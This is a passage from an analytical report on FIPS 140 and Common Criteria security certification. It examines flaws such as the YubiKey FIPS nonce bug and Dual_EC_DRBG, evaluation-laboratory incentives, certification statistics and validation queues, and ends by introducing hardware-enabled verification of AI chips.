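U-Boot's maintainer did not immediately welcome the reports, which Binarly had prepared with help from AI tools. Rini (2026) wrote in *Multiple vulnerabilities in the U-Boot FIT image signature verification logic* that "the hard part has rarely been finding a bug" and that the work lies in confirming and fixing it. As AI tools make flaws easier to find, that work will probably be a heavier burden for vendors of validated products, who need a laboratory for every fix.

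### Caused by a requirement: the YubiKey FIPS series

In 2019, Yubico disclosed that the FIPS 140-2 validated version of its YubiKey, sold for government customers, could produce weak signatures. The ordinary YubiKey did not have this problem. This account is based on 808bits' summary of Yubico's advisory.

FIPS 140-2 required a module to test itself whenever it was switched on. In firmware versions 4.4.2 and 4.4.4, these self-tests left predictable data in a buffer that the security key later used as a source of random values. Up to 80 bits of a 256-bit ECDSA nonce could therefore be predictable. The attack on the STMicroelectronics TPM required 35 signatures with eight known bits each. With 80 known bits per signature, as few as four signatures might be enough to recover the private key.

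The evaluation covered every function involved. The laboratory had to check that the self-tests ran, that the signature algorithm was correct and that the module generated random numbers by an approved method. But the fault was in how these functions shared memory. A signature with a partly predictable nonce is still mathematically valid, so checking signatures would not have revealed the fault. A long sample of random output would also have looked normal, because the fault affected only the values used soon after power-up. A tester would have had to restart the key many times and compare the first random values to find it.

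The leftover data came from start-up tests that FIPS required, and in that sense the requirements caused the flaw, as 808bits writes. But the mistake was Yubico's, since Yubico could have met the same requirement safely by clearing the buffer. Every required feature adds code that can contain errors. FIPS 140-3 kept the start-up tests, so the same kind of mistake remains possible.

Yubico recalled and replaced the affected keys. According to 808bits, Yubico had already corrected the firmware but could ship replacements only after NIST certified the new version. Until then, a customer who needed a validated key had to keep using one with a known flaw.

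### In the approved algorithm: Dual_EC_DRBG

Dual_EC_DRBG is an algorithm for generating random numbers that NIST approved in the 2000s. It was the default generator in BSAFE, a FIPS-validated software library from the company RSA, according to 808bits. Many cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency designed the algorithm with a backdoor.

The algorithm uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, $P$ and $Q$, and a secret internal number $s$. In each round, it outputs most of the digits of $sQ$'s first coordinate, and uses the first coordinate of $sP$ as its next secret number. Now suppose that someone knows a number $e$ for which $P = eQ$. Then

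$$e \cdot (sQ) = s \cdot (eQ) = sP.$$

Anyone who knows the number $e$ for which $P = eQ$ can try the possible values of the digits missing from one output, work out the generator's next secret number, and compute everything it will produce from then on. Whoever chose the two points could have known $e$ by starting with $Q$, picking $e$ and calculating $P$. Nobody else could detect this from the points, because finding $e$ would require solving a problem whose difficulty elliptic-curve cryptography depends on.

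Algorithm testing covered this function completely but could not have found the weakness, because a module that implements the backdoor faithfully gives the correct answers. If developers substituted their own points to remove the backdoor, the module would fail the test. According to 808bits, the certificates were accurate throughout because the algorithm was approved and the modules implemented it correctly.

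NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG from its recommendations in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden had strengthened suspicions that it contained a backdoor. Better testing of modules would have made no difference, because the suspected flaw was in the standard itself. But certificates list the approved algorithms in each module, so a buyer who doubted the standard could have avoided modules that used this generator and chosen ones that used another NIST-approved generator.

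Shaanan Cohney and colleagues also found modules with dangerously flawed random number generators by reading FIPS security policies, according to Janovsky and colleagues. Vendors had published these documents to obtain their certificates.

### From cases to rates

These cases show that attackers can obtain keys from devices with high-grade certificates, but not how often such devices fail, because researchers tend to choose products that are widely used and easy to buy, and they rarely publish attacks that didn't work. Certified devices with no published flaws may be sound, or nobody may have examined them closely.

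Moghimi and colleagues came closer than most to a fair sample because they reported results for every TPM they tested. Of three separate TPM chips, STMicroelectronics' leaked its ECDSA key, Infineon's had uneven timing that they could not exploit, and Nuvoton's signed in constant time. Three chips are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and EUCLEAK, discovered later, showed that the Infineon result had not established that the chip was secure.

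Case reports also rarely compare certified products with uncertified ones. Moghimi and colleagues recovered the key from Intel's firmware TPM, for which they mention no certificate, after about 1,300 signatures, compared with 40,000 for the certified STMicroelectronics chip. Certification might have contributed to that difference, but so might the way each company wrote its code.

Failures are difficult to count. EUCLEAK can be counted as one programming error, as about 80 evaluations that missed it, or as a vast number of affected devices, and each choice gives a different failure rate. Patel catalogues evaluation failures ranging from missing documents to a certified payment terminal that researchers defeated with a paperclip, but makes no claim about how common any of them are and leaves that question to studies of the whole certificate record.

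## What the public record of certificates shows

Estimating how often certified products fail requires counting the products without known flaws as well. NIST and the Common Criteria schemes publish their certificates and supporting documents, so the data for this count are public, but most are in PDFs meant for people to read one at a time. Researchers at Masaryk University in Czechia built the sec-certs tool to process these documents in bulk. Janovsky and colleagues used it to analyse the whole Common Criteria record, which included 1,631 active certificates, 3,725 archived ones and more than 10,000 documents.

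### Matching certificates to published flaws

The US National Vulnerability Database lists published flaws by CVE number, the standard identifier for vulnerabilities. For each flaw, it gives the affected products in a fixed format with fields for vendor, product and version. It does not include certificates, so the sec-certs tool has to match products by name. The tool takes the manufacturer and title from a certificate and selects the database's product entries with the same vendor and a compatible version. It then counts the character insertions and deletions needed to turn one name into the other. If the names are similar enough, the tool links the certificate to every flaw listed for that entry.

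Two of the researchers checked 100 matched certificates by hand. The tool's matches were correct 89 percent of the time, and 81 of the certificates had no wrong match. That accuracy is good enough for statistics on thousands of products, but a correct match only shows that two names refer to the same product. The vendor may have patched the certified version, or the flaw may be in a part of the product that nobody evaluated. The tool also misses flaws. It found a matching product entry for only 13 percent of certificates, partly because many products have no entry.

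Janovsky and colleagues linked 88 active and 274 archived certificates to at least one published flaw, about 7 percent of the total. About 41 percent of the flaws were already in the database when the product received its certificate. The certified version may have included the fix, but the public documents don't show whether it did. The most common flaws were buffer overflows, poor input checking and leaks of sensitive information, much the same as in open-source software.

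The study provides the least evidence about the products closest to a hardware root of trust. Of all the smart-card certificates, the tool linked only 23 to a flaw, and in each case the flaw was either ROCA or a side-channel attack on the chip in Google's Titan security key. Janovsky and colleagues attribute this to the smart-card industry not using the CVE system as its main way to report vulnerabilities. They left smart cards out of the rest of their statistics, which therefore mostly describe products such as operating systems and network equipment.

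### Higher levels and milder flaws

If evaluation works, products that went through a stricter one should have fewer and less severe flaws. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when they are opposite and 0 when they are unrelated. They counted only flaws published while the certificate was valid. These are some of their results:

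| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Scope of configuration management (ALC_CMS) | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Handling of reported flaws (ALC_FLR) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The assurance level has almost no relation to the number of flaws. Its relation to severity is clearer and is the best statistical evidence for certification in the record. The paper overstates this relation by calling it strong. A correlation of −0.28 means the assurance level accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in the severity ranking.

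Evaluation may not explain even that 8 percent, because the analysis leaves out smart cards but does not otherwise adjust for the type of product. Flaws that attackers can exploit over a network get higher severity scores, and makers of different kinds of product aim for different assurance levels. If network equipment tends to have lower assurance levels than products that attackers can only reach locally, the correlation would appear even if evaluators found no flaws.

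The last row of the table shows that, surprisingly, products whose vendors had committed to stricter procedures for handling reported flaws had slightly more published flaws. The researchers tested only for negative correlations and reported that they found no positive ones. But their p-value of 0.994 for the number of flaws corresponds to about 0.006 in a test for a positive correlation, which would have met their threshold of 0.01. A likely explanation is that vendors with a good procedure publish more of the flaws that people report to them. In that case, a low number of published flaws may mean that the product is sound or that the vendor publishes few of the flaws reported to it.

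### How a flaw spreads through references

Certificates often cite other certificates. A passport's certificate may cite that of its chip, which may cite that of a cryptographic library. *Chain of trust* (2024), a follow-up study based on sec-certs, links product A to product B if A's certification report or security target mentions B's certificate number. It found 2,712 such links among 5,394 products.

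Someone who learns of a flaw in a chip can follow these links backwards to products that may contain it. The researchers found the 119 further certificates for ROCA this way. For the Titan attack, sec-certs linked seven certificates directly, and a search of the network found 15 more that cited the vulnerable NXP library, mostly for electronic passports. According to Janovsky and colleagues, this took 15 minutes, whereas the people who discovered the attack had spent half a day to a day searching for affected products by hand.

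Someone still has to check the results. A document may cite another certificate without using that product as a component, and a product may contain a vulnerable library without using the faulty function. Links can also be missing. The researchers started from the two products in the confidential ROCA memo and reached more than a hundred certificates, but not the one for Estonia's identity card, which shared only the library with them. To find it, an expert had to recognise that the library was the connection and start again from every chip that used it.

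The same method is harder to apply to FIPS 140 because its certificate numbers are plain integers. A program can easily recognise "BSI-DSZ-CC-0758-2012" in a document, but it can't easily tell whether "3503" is a certificate number.

### The FIPS 140-3 Corpus

Ryan Hurst's FIPS 140-3 Corpus is a database that combines certificates, security policies, firmware versions and lists of algorithms. It showed that some validated modules use U-Boot. Hurst advises Binarly and disclosed this when introducing the database on Unmitigated Risk in July 2026. Binarly benefits if buyers conclude that certificates are not enough, which is a reason to examine Hurst's interpretations carefully.

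The corpus had 854 module records in December 2026. NIST has validated more than 5,000 modules since the program began, but most were validated only under the older standards, and the corpus leaves those out.

The corpus shows how quickly new cryptography reaches validated products. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) found that 23 of the 854 records covered at least one of two post-quantum algorithms, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Of these, 17 were for software and six for HSMs. None was for a TPM or a security processor inside a larger chip, so a buyer could not have found such a part in the corpus that signed its attestations with validated ML-DSA.

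### OpenSSL 3.5

OpenSSL is an open-source library that many programs use for encryption. Its developers keep the functions that need validation in a separate component, the FIPS provider. The public record shows how long validation took for the first version with the new algorithms:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenSSL releases version 3.5, with ML-KEM and ML-DSA |
| October 9, 2025 | OpenSSL and its laboratory announce that they have submitted version 3.5.4 |
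| July 11, 2026 | The CMVP has the laboratory's answers to its comments |
| September 7, 2026 | The submission is at the same stage |
| November 2026 | The CMVP issues certificate #5586, which covers version 3.5.9 |

The whole process took about 19 months, about 13 of them after the submission. HackerNoon's *Lightship Security and the OpenSSL Corporation Submit OpenSSL 3.5.4 for FIPS 140-3* (2025), a press release, quoted OpenSSL's president as calling the module "completed, tested, and ready" when it was submitted. The entries for July and September come from *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) and a later snapshot, both by sec-certs, which saves a copy of the CMVP's queue every day.

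The version number changed between submission and certificate, so the code changed while the module was in the queue. But someone who wanted validated ML-DSA from OpenSSL had to wait until November 2026, and users of finished products may have to wait longer. Hurst points out that a manufacturer may have built its own copy of OpenSSL into a program, and updating the library on the computer does not update that copy. The manufacturer has to release a new build and test it in the environments it supports.

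### The queue

The security engine on Amazon's Nitro card, like Intel's FNIC module, spent most of its time on the CMVP's list waiting for a reviewer. According to sec-certs, it was on the list for at least 377 days until June 2026. It waited for 329 of those days, and the review itself took 25.

The queue has since become much shorter:

| Date | Modules in the queue |
|---|---|
| September 24, 2025 | 236 |
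| February 11, 2026 | 279 |
| April 15, 2026 | 331 |
| July 11, 2026 | 272 |
| August 4, 2026 | 226 |
| August 28, 2026 | 191 |
| September 7, 2026 | 201 |
| November 20, 2026 | 183 |

The first figure comes from Lawlor and the last from NIST. The April figure comes from hackidle, an unofficial copy of the CMVP's lists. The others come from sec-certs, including its page of daily totals, *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*.

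Lawlor estimated in October 2025 that the program had about 15 people to do this work, and reported that the CMVP aimed to eliminate the queue by mid-2026, partly through more focused reviews of some modules, such as Level 1 software. The CMVP missed that date but has since nearly cleared the queue. On November 20, only 13 of the 173 modules that NIST listed by name were waiting for a review to begin, and nine of those had joined the queue within the previous month. The rest were under review, with the laboratory or in some other stage. If focused reviews explain the improvement, the government may have reviewed some newly certified modules less closely than older ones.

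Certificate numbers give a rough idea of the current wait. The YubiHSM 2 received number 5302 on June 3, 2026, and by December 3 the CMVP had reached at least 5601. That is about 50 certificates a month, so a queue of 183 would take less than four months to clear. Vendors seem to have expected a longer wait. In February, the Linux company CIQ (2026) expected a certificate for its post-quantum library in the second quarter of 2027, but received one by early December 2026.

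An outsider cannot always use the list to follow a particular product. Nvidia's Vera security module was waiting for review on September 7, but no Nvidia module appeared by name on November 20. The CMVP may have validated it, Nvidia may have withdrawn it, or it may be one of the ten modules that NIST counted without naming, since listing is voluntary, according to NIST's *Modules In Process*.

### The validated version or the patched one

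Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in a validated module and the vendor releases a fix a month later. Until the CMVP adds the fixed version to the certificate, an operator who must use validated cryptography can either keep the validated version, which attackers now know how to exploit, or install the fix and run an unvalidated module.

*Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, an article on Unmitigated Risk, reports that 324 of 415 modules validated under FIPS 140-3 (78 percent) had no public update recorded after their first validation. Hurst thinks the rules keep old code in use. In a comment on the article, reader Peter Hesse blamed the incentives, saying that changing code is expensive for a vendor and means a wait of a year or more, so leaving a bug alone is cheaper.

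The figure of 78 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how old the validations are, and Hurst does not give their ages. If vendors update modules at random moments, on average $r$ times a year, the share with no update after $t$ years is

$$e^{-rt}.$$

If modules received an average of one update every four years, 78 percent would have none after one year. If 78 percent still had none after three years, the average would be one update every twelve years. An update every four years might be acceptable for a small, stable chip, but one every twelve years would be alarming for almost any product.

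A missing update also doesn't prove that the vendor stopped maintaining the product. There may have been nothing to fix, or the vendor may have fixed code outside the cryptographic boundary, which needs no revalidation. Or the vendor may have moved on to a new version with its own certificate. For instance, Amazon's AWS-LC 4 library has two certificates, and AWS-LC 5 was already under review in November. If Amazon puts its fixes into version 5, the record for version 4 may never show an update, even though Amazon is still working on the library.

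The rules also allow vendors to fix a validated module. Under FIPS 140-2, the CMVP had a special procedure for flaws with a CVE number. It waived its fee, handled the submission as quickly as a minor change, and updated the existing certificate, according to atsec's *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020). FIPS 140-3 has a similar procedure with a reduced set of tests. Some vendors update often. sec-certs' *KeyPair FIPS Object Module for OpenSSL* lists eight validation dates between August 2019 and June 2023 for one FIPS 140-2 certificate. Hesse complains that a module patched many times looks identical to one that has never been changed. The validation dates show the difference, but they do not show which updates fixed a flaw.

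Hurst's claim that users are years behind "in the best case" is therefore too strong. But the conflict is real. In 2019, Yubico's customers had to wait for a validated replacement for a faulty key. The special procedure helps only once a flaw has a CVE number, and the vendor still has to pay a laboratory. Operators face the conflict until the laboratory and the CMVP finish their work, so a shorter queue improves security as well as convenience.

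Common Criteria schemes let vendors make small changes through maintenance updates, without a new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such updates to products with flaws that became public after certification. One update left the vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. Another fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three were public before it. In several, flaws were dismissed as outside the scope of the evaluation, with the reasons given in a confidential report.

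### Does certification reduce flaws?

The record cannot answer this yet, because the number of published flaws also depends on how hard people look. If a product has $F$ flaws and researchers find and publish a share $a$ of them, the record will show $aF$. Comparing certified products ($c$) with uncertified ones ($u$) gives

$$\frac{\text{published}_c}{\text{published}_u} = \frac{a_c}{a_u} \cdot \frac{F_c}{F_u}.$$

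If certification halved the number of flaws, but certified products attracted twice as much scrutiny because governments use them, certified and uncertified products would have the same number of reported flaws. The bias can also go the other way, because few researchers can study HSM firmware. Unmitigated Risk notes that the firmware is almost never public and that vendors often encrypt it. An HSM may therefore have fewer reported flaws than OpenSSL, whose code anyone can read, even if it contains more flaws.

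Neither sec-certs nor the corpus has a comparison group of uncertified products. sec-certs can compare high assurance levels with low ones, but vendors choose the level. Companies that apply for a strict evaluation may already have better engineers, so a difference between levels would not show that the evaluation itself improved security.

A convincing study would compare pairs of similar products, one certified and one not, matched by function, age, code size and number of users. The best pairs would come from the same vendor, such as the ordinary and FIPS versions of the YubiKey. Independent researchers would spend the same time on each product, with the same access to code and samples and, if possible, without knowing which one was certified. This would make $a$ roughly equal for both groups, so a difference in the flaws found would reflect a difference in the flaws present.

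A study that relied on published flaws instead would need a large sample. Suppose 6.8 percent of uncertified products had a published flaw, the share sec-certs found among certified products, and certification halved that rate. The study would need about 650 products in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A dedicated search would find flaws in more of the products, so it would need a far smaller sample.

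Matching cannot remove every difference between vendors that seek certification and those that don't. Researchers could avoid that problem by comparing the version of a module that a vendor first brings to the laboratory with the version that the CMVP eventually validates. The comparison would show which flaws testing and review had removed, but not which ones the vendor had already fixed in preparation. To measure what laboratories miss, someone could plant known flaws in test modules and count how many the laboratories report. The CMVP could also randomly assign modules to full or focused review and see whether the full reviews find more flaws.

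Such a study should also measure how long each flaw goes unfixed, because certification may reduce the number of flaws but delay the fixes. If certification removed 30 percent of flaws but doubled the time to install a fix from two months to four, users' total time exposed to known flaws would rise by 40 percent.

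## What evaluators and economists say about the process

Without a study comparing certified products with similar uncertified ones, much of what outsiders know about how thoroughly laboratories examine products comes from economists who have studied the laboratories' incentives and a former evaluator who has described the work.

### The incentive argument

Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation* begins with the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 used cars for sale. Half are worth $2,000 and half are worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which. At an average price of $1,500, the owners of good cars won't sell, so the price falls towards $1,000 and almost all the cars left on the market are bad. An inspector whom both sides trusted would solve this problem, which is largely why certification exists, but someone has to choose and pay the inspector.

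Security evaluators at first worked for the government. The Ware Report, a 1970 study for the US Department of Defense, recommended that testers act for the agency responsible for the system, according to *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012). The National Security Agency later evaluated products itself, but an evaluation often took two to three years, so certified products lagged well behind the market. European governments then let commercial laboratories do the less demanding evaluations at the vendor's expense, and the Common Criteria adopted this model. FIPS 140 laboratories also work for the vendor. Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons for the change, but they argue that it created a conflict of interest.

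Their argument has three steps. The vendor chooses the laboratory, and will prefer one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. The buyer sees the laboratory's name on the certificate but not how thorough its testing was, and so has no reason to pay more for a product that a strict laboratory tested. If the laboratory misses a flaw, the loss falls on the buyer or the buyer's customers, who have no contract with the laboratory.

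A simple calculation shows how much depends on the last step. Suppose that a product has a flaw that will eventually cause a loss $L$, and that the vendor will bear a share $r$ of it through lost sales, recalls or lawsuits. A strict laboratory charges $\Delta f$ more than a lenient one, and its chance of finding the flaw is higher by $\Delta q$. If the laboratory does find the flaw, the vendor must spend $D$ on repairs and delay. The strict laboratory is the cheaper choice only if

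$$\Delta q\,(rL - D) > \Delta f.$$

A vendor who bears none of the loss from a missed flaw will always do better with the lenient laboratory. But a vendor who bears even a small share may prefer the strict one. In an invented example, the flaw would cause a loss of $10 million and cost $200,000 to repair, and the strict laboratory charges $50,000 more but is 30 percentage points more likely to find it. The vendor would then prefer the strict laboratory if it expected to bear more than about 3.7 percent of the loss. It might bear that much through damage to its reputation or through replacing products, as Yubico had to do with its faulty FIPS keys.

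The argument is also weaker when the buyer suffers from a failure and can do something about it. Anderson and Fuloria expect certification to work better for industrial control systems, because the companies that buy them bear the damage and can insist on a proper evaluation. The argument is strongest when someone other than the buyer has to rely on the product. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that in such cases manufacturers should perhaps not be entirely free to choose the laboratory or the type and level of certification.

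Certification can attract untrustworthy sellers. In *Economics*, Moore cites Ben Edelman's finding that 5.4 percent of websites with a TRUSTe privacy seal were malicious, compared with 2.5 percent of all sites. A certificate signals quality only if a good vendor can get it more cheaply than a bad one. FIPS 140-3 probably meets this condition better than TRUSTe, because a vendor with a faulty module has to pay for repairs and further testing. NIST's old figures suggest that many vendors did correct flaws during the process.

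### The PIN-entry device

In the best-known example, from banking, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009) examined the two most widely used PIN entry devices in Britain, made by Ingenico and Dione, in *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices*. They had bought the devices online for less than 20 dollars each. Visa had approved both. Under its rules, manufacturers could qualify in several ways, including by showing that defeating the tamper detection would cost more than 25,000 dollars per device.

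Both devices protected the banks' and merchants' secrets fairly well, but the customer's card details and PIN passed unencrypted along a connection that the tamper sensors did not properly cover. The researchers tapped it with a bent paperclip on one model and a needle on the other. A criminal could have used the data to make a working copy of the card's magnetic strip.

Customers had chosen neither the device nor the laboratory, yet when they reported fraud, banks often told them they must have been careless with their card and PIN. The banks had also saved perhaps a dollar per card, on 70 million accounts, by issuing cards that could not encrypt the PIN. According to Drimer and colleagues, this saving gave the banks a reason to pretend that the connection could be protected.

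The researchers then asked for the evaluation reports. APACS, the banks' trade association, had accepted a separate evaluation of the Ingenico device, but it refused to release the report or name the laboratory. It also said the attack was harder than the researchers claimed and not worthwhile for criminals. GCHQ, the British agency responsible for the Common Criteria, explained that the device was "Common Criteria evaluated" but not "Common Criteria certified". A licensed laboratory had examined it, but no government body had reviewed the laboratory's work. Later accounts, including Patel's, call the device certified, but its only certification was Visa's approval.

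The case is good evidence that a very cheap attack can defeat an approved device. It is weaker evidence against FIPS 140-3 or full Common Criteria certification, because both include the government review that was missing here. It also does not prove that the laboratory was lenient. Drimer and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a small, cheap device that met the requirements, so whoever wrote them was partly at fault. The laboratory should still have failed the device, even if the requirements were impossible to meet.

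### Do the safeguards answer the argument?

Governments rely on accreditation, review and prescribed tests to keep laboratories honest.

The National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which is part of NIST, accredits the FIPS 140 laboratories. Under the rules in NIST's manual, NVLAP inspects each laboratory on site after its first year and every two years after that, and may also visit unannounced. The manual also requires each laboratory to keep at least two testers who have passed the program's exam, and to submit at least two reports a year after its first year. These are sensible checks on competence, but the incentive argument is about a competent laboratory that chooses not to look very hard, and only the threat of losing its accreditation would deter that.

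Critics have doubted that laboratories face a real threat of losing their licences. Anderson and Fuloria wrote that they knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, as did Murdoch and colleagues. NVLAP has at least suspended one. NIST's *Reinstatement of Accreditation of SysTest Labs, Incorporated* (2009) ended a four-month suspension of a laboratory that tested voting systems. For cryptography, NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-86-2015* (2015) added penalty points to the rules on suspension, three years after Murdoch and colleagues published their criticism. Since April 2023, NVLAP has received a monthly report covering the previous two years' points, according to NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-149-2023* (2023).

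The CMVP can also assign a laboratory penalty points for missing a flaw that someone finds after validation. But a laboratory with an otherwise clean record would have to be caught in three serious failures within two years to reach the threshold for suspension.

Regulators can have reasons not to challenge a laboratory's work. In the late 1990s, the British government objected to French proposals for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. The French had an English laboratory evaluate requirements that suited French industry. According to Anderson and Fuloria, Britain gave way because challenging the evaluation would have undermined confidence in its own laboratories. The CMVP may also be reluctant to act against a laboratory, since suspending one would disrupt its customers' validations. Replacing it would also be hard at present, because NVLAP and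 the CMVP stopped accepting applications from new laboratories in March 2026 (NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026* (2026)).

Government review is a better answer, and the critics think it matters. Murdoch and colleagues say its absence removed the pressure on the laboratory in the PIN-device case. But reviewers can only judge what the laboratory recorded. Patel gives the example of a device that correctly rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection. The recorded traffic shows that the connection closed, but not why, so the reviewer must rely partly on the tester's notes.

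Prescribed tests do the most to limit leniency, because a laboratory that skips one leaves a gap in its report. They also make it important who writes the tests. American standards for high-security locks required a lock to resist picking for a set time, but did not mention "bumping", a quick way to open many of them with a modified key and a soft hammer. Anderson and Fuloria say that vendors had in effect written the standards and had tested against threats they could handle. NIST writes the FIPS 140-3 guidance itself, but may draw on a forum of vendors, laboratories and users when answering questions about the requirements. The forum provides technical knowledge, but also includes people who benefit from easier tests.

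These safeguards make it risky for a laboratory to skip a required test. They give it little reason to look for anything else.

### Nine ways an evaluation can fail

Patel evaluated network and server products at an accredited US laboratory, and sorts the recurring failures of Common Criteria evaluations into nine classes:

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Scope | The boundary leaves out functions that buyers rely on, or includes parts that the vendor cannot document |
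| Choice of requirements | The vendor claims conformity to a standard set of requirements that the product cannot meet |
| Claims | The product behaves differently from its description, for instance offering nine encryption options instead of twelve |
| Evidence | The documents or test records do not support the verdict |
| Cryptography | The vendor cannot vouch for a library or noise source that another company made |
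| Test coverage | Testing is thinnest where it is hardest |
| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack |
| Guidance | The instructions do not lead to the configuration that the laboratory tested |
| After certification | Updates and changed settings take the product away from what the laboratory tested |

Patel's account covers one evaluator's experience at one laboratory under one national scheme between 2019 and 2021, and Patel does not say how often the events described occurred. Confidentiality rules prevented Patel from describing particular clients, so every product named in the paper comes from published sources. The account is most useful for explaining how a competent laboratory can follow the rules and still miss things.

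Patel also complicates the economists' account by tracing seven of the nine classes largely to ordinary vendor decisions, often made long before the evaluation starts, such as licensing a chip whose noise source the vendor can't describe. None of the seven requires bribery or a lenient laboratory.

Problems with cryptography apply fully to FIPS 140-3, because Patel's examples involve NIST's own rules on algorithm testing and entropy. Choosing the wrong set of requirements is less of a risk because the standard has only one set, but a vendor can still aim for a level that the product cannot reach.

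### Functions outside the boundary

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the security target can state that something outside the product will handle a security function. For example, if it states that a company's central directory checks passwords, the laboratory assumes this works and does not test it. Each assumption may be reasonable, but with enough of them the evaluation covers very little. Patel blames marketing departments that want to certify as much as possible, and consultants who look for the smallest claim a laboratory can evaluate.

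FIPS 140-3 has the same weakness because the vendor draws the cryptographic boundary. The IBM 4758, an HSM used by banks, was the first device to reach Level 4 under FIPS 140. Its validation covered the hardware and core software, but not the IBM program that enforced the banks' rules about keys. One rule was that no single person should be able to learn a 112-bit key. The program therefore would not export such a key encrypted under a 56-bit key, which an attacker could find by trying every possibility.

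Each 112-bit key consisted of two 56-bit halves, and the program did not bind the halves together. Murdoch and colleagues describe how an attacker could have the device generate two 56-bit keys, find each by exhaustive search, and combine them into a 112-bit key that the program accepted as strong. This took at most

$$2^{56} + 2^{56} = 2^{57}$$

trials instead of $2^{112}$, or about two days in 2001. The attacker could then export the device's other keys under the known one and decrypt them. The tamper sensors made no difference, because nobody had to open the device. According to Anderson and Fuloria, most of IBM's customers had not realised that the certificate left this program out.

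### Thin tests

Evaluators can easily test a product that acts as a server, since they control the computer that connects to it. If the product starts the connection, they may have no way to vary its behaviour, and Patel sometimes had to copy test tools onto the device. Some requirements concern failures that are hard to cause from outside, such as a noise source that wears out. The vendor may then supply a special version for the test, which differs slightly from the one customers receive. The certificate records a pass the same way in all these cases.

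The tests also take requirements one at a time. With 40 requirements there are already

$$\frac{40 \times 39}{2} = 780$$

pairs that could interfere with each other, and no laboratory will test them all.

More detailed instructions do not remove these problems. FIPS 140-3 also allows emulators for some error tests, and the YubiKey FIPS flaw arose from the interaction of two functions that each seemed to work. FIPS 140-3 laboratories do have the advantage of inspecting source code, so they can check some behaviour that they can't trigger.

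### A limited search for vulnerabilities

This class is the furthest from Patel's own work, and this account relies mainly on published sources. In the US version of the Common Criteria, evaluators search public sources for known vulnerabilities that might affect the product, then test whether they can be exploited. They assume an attacker with basic attack potential, who has little time, standard equipment and only public information.

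The search depends on knowing what is in the product. If the vendor has not disclosed that the firmware contains an old encryption library, the evaluator has no reason to look up that library's flaws. Finding unknown flaws cannot be reduced to a procedure. It depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time, and Patel expects commercial pressure to have the most effect here.

FIPS 140-3 mostly avoids that pressure by requiring less of testers. They do attack seals and enclosures, but the standard does not require them to study the design and invent their own attacks on the firmware. This gives a lenient laboratory less room to skip work, but it also gives a strict one less room to find problems that the standard did not anticipate.

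### Instructions that lead somewhere else

A Common Criteria certificate applies only to the configuration the laboratory tested. An administrator is supposed to reproduce that configuration by following the vendor's instructions, and the evaluator is usually the first outsider to try them. Patel describes missing steps, menus the vendor had since renamed, mistakes that ended in a factory reset, and settings that disappeared when the device restarted. Vendors also tend to put these instructions in a separate supplement, so an administrator who uses the ordinary manual can run a certified product for years outside the certified configuration.

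A FIPS 140-3 certificate can also depend on the owner following instructions, as the caveat on the YubiHSM 2's certificate shows. Patel recommends that Common Criteria products have a command that reports whether the device is in its certified configuration. FIPS 140-3 requires indicators for approved algorithms, but they need not confirm that the owner followed every installation step.

### Why the laboratory's report stays confidential

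The public can read a module's FIPS 140-3 certificate and security policy, but not the laboratory's test report. Common Criteria schemes publish the security target and a certification report that summarises the results, while the full evaluation technical report goes only to the scheme.

Full test reports are not published, mainly because laboratories see source code and design documents that vendors want to keep from competitors. NIST calls the protection of this information "paramount to the success and credibility" of its programs, and laboratory staff must sign non-disclosure agreements. Vendors would probably show laboratories less if they expected it to be published. A full report could also help attackers find the parts of a product that were tested least.

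Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't find out which tests the laboratory ran on the real device, how far it searched for vulnerabilities, or whether the product passed easily or barely. They also can't compare laboratories, so a careful laboratory has trouble earning a reputation that buyers would pay for, and the second step of the incentive argument remains largely unanswered. A researcher who wants to challenge a FIPS validation must identify the assertion that the module violates without seeing why the laboratory thought the module satisfied it.

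Withholding evaluation reports does the most harm in a dispute. Murdoch and colleagues report that banks asked courts to accept certification as evidence against customers but frequently withheld the reports, so the customers' experts could not check what the evaluation had left out. The Common Criteria and FIPS 140 are more open than those banking schemes, but Janovsky and colleagues wrote more than a decade later that the lack of transparency Murdoch and colleagues had criticised still prevailed.

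Schemes could publish more without revealing trade secrets. Patel suggests machine-readable certificates that state the exact configuration tested, how far the vulnerability search went, and where testing was thorough or thin. Patel thinks designing the format would be the easier part, and it is uncertain whether buyers would read the certificates.

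## What an AI governance verifier needs to know

Patel doubts that ordinary buyers would read a more detailed certificate, but a government checking a rival's AI chips would read all of it, because it can't open most of the chips and has to act on the data they report. Several research groups have designed such checks, all of which depend on hardware owned by the party being checked.

### Proposals that depend on protected hardware

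*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most detailed design, flexHEG. A *guarantee processor* monitors an AI accelerator, checks its work against agreed rules and signs a statement of the result. The company can show this statement to an outsider without revealing its model or data. A *secure enclosure* around the hardware protects it from tampering by the owner.

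How strong the enclosure must be depends on the agreement. Verifying past use only requires that tampering leave traces an inspector can find. To guarantee future use, the enclosure must disable the accelerator before the owner bypasses the guarantee processor, for instance by discharging capacitors into the accelerator's circuits.

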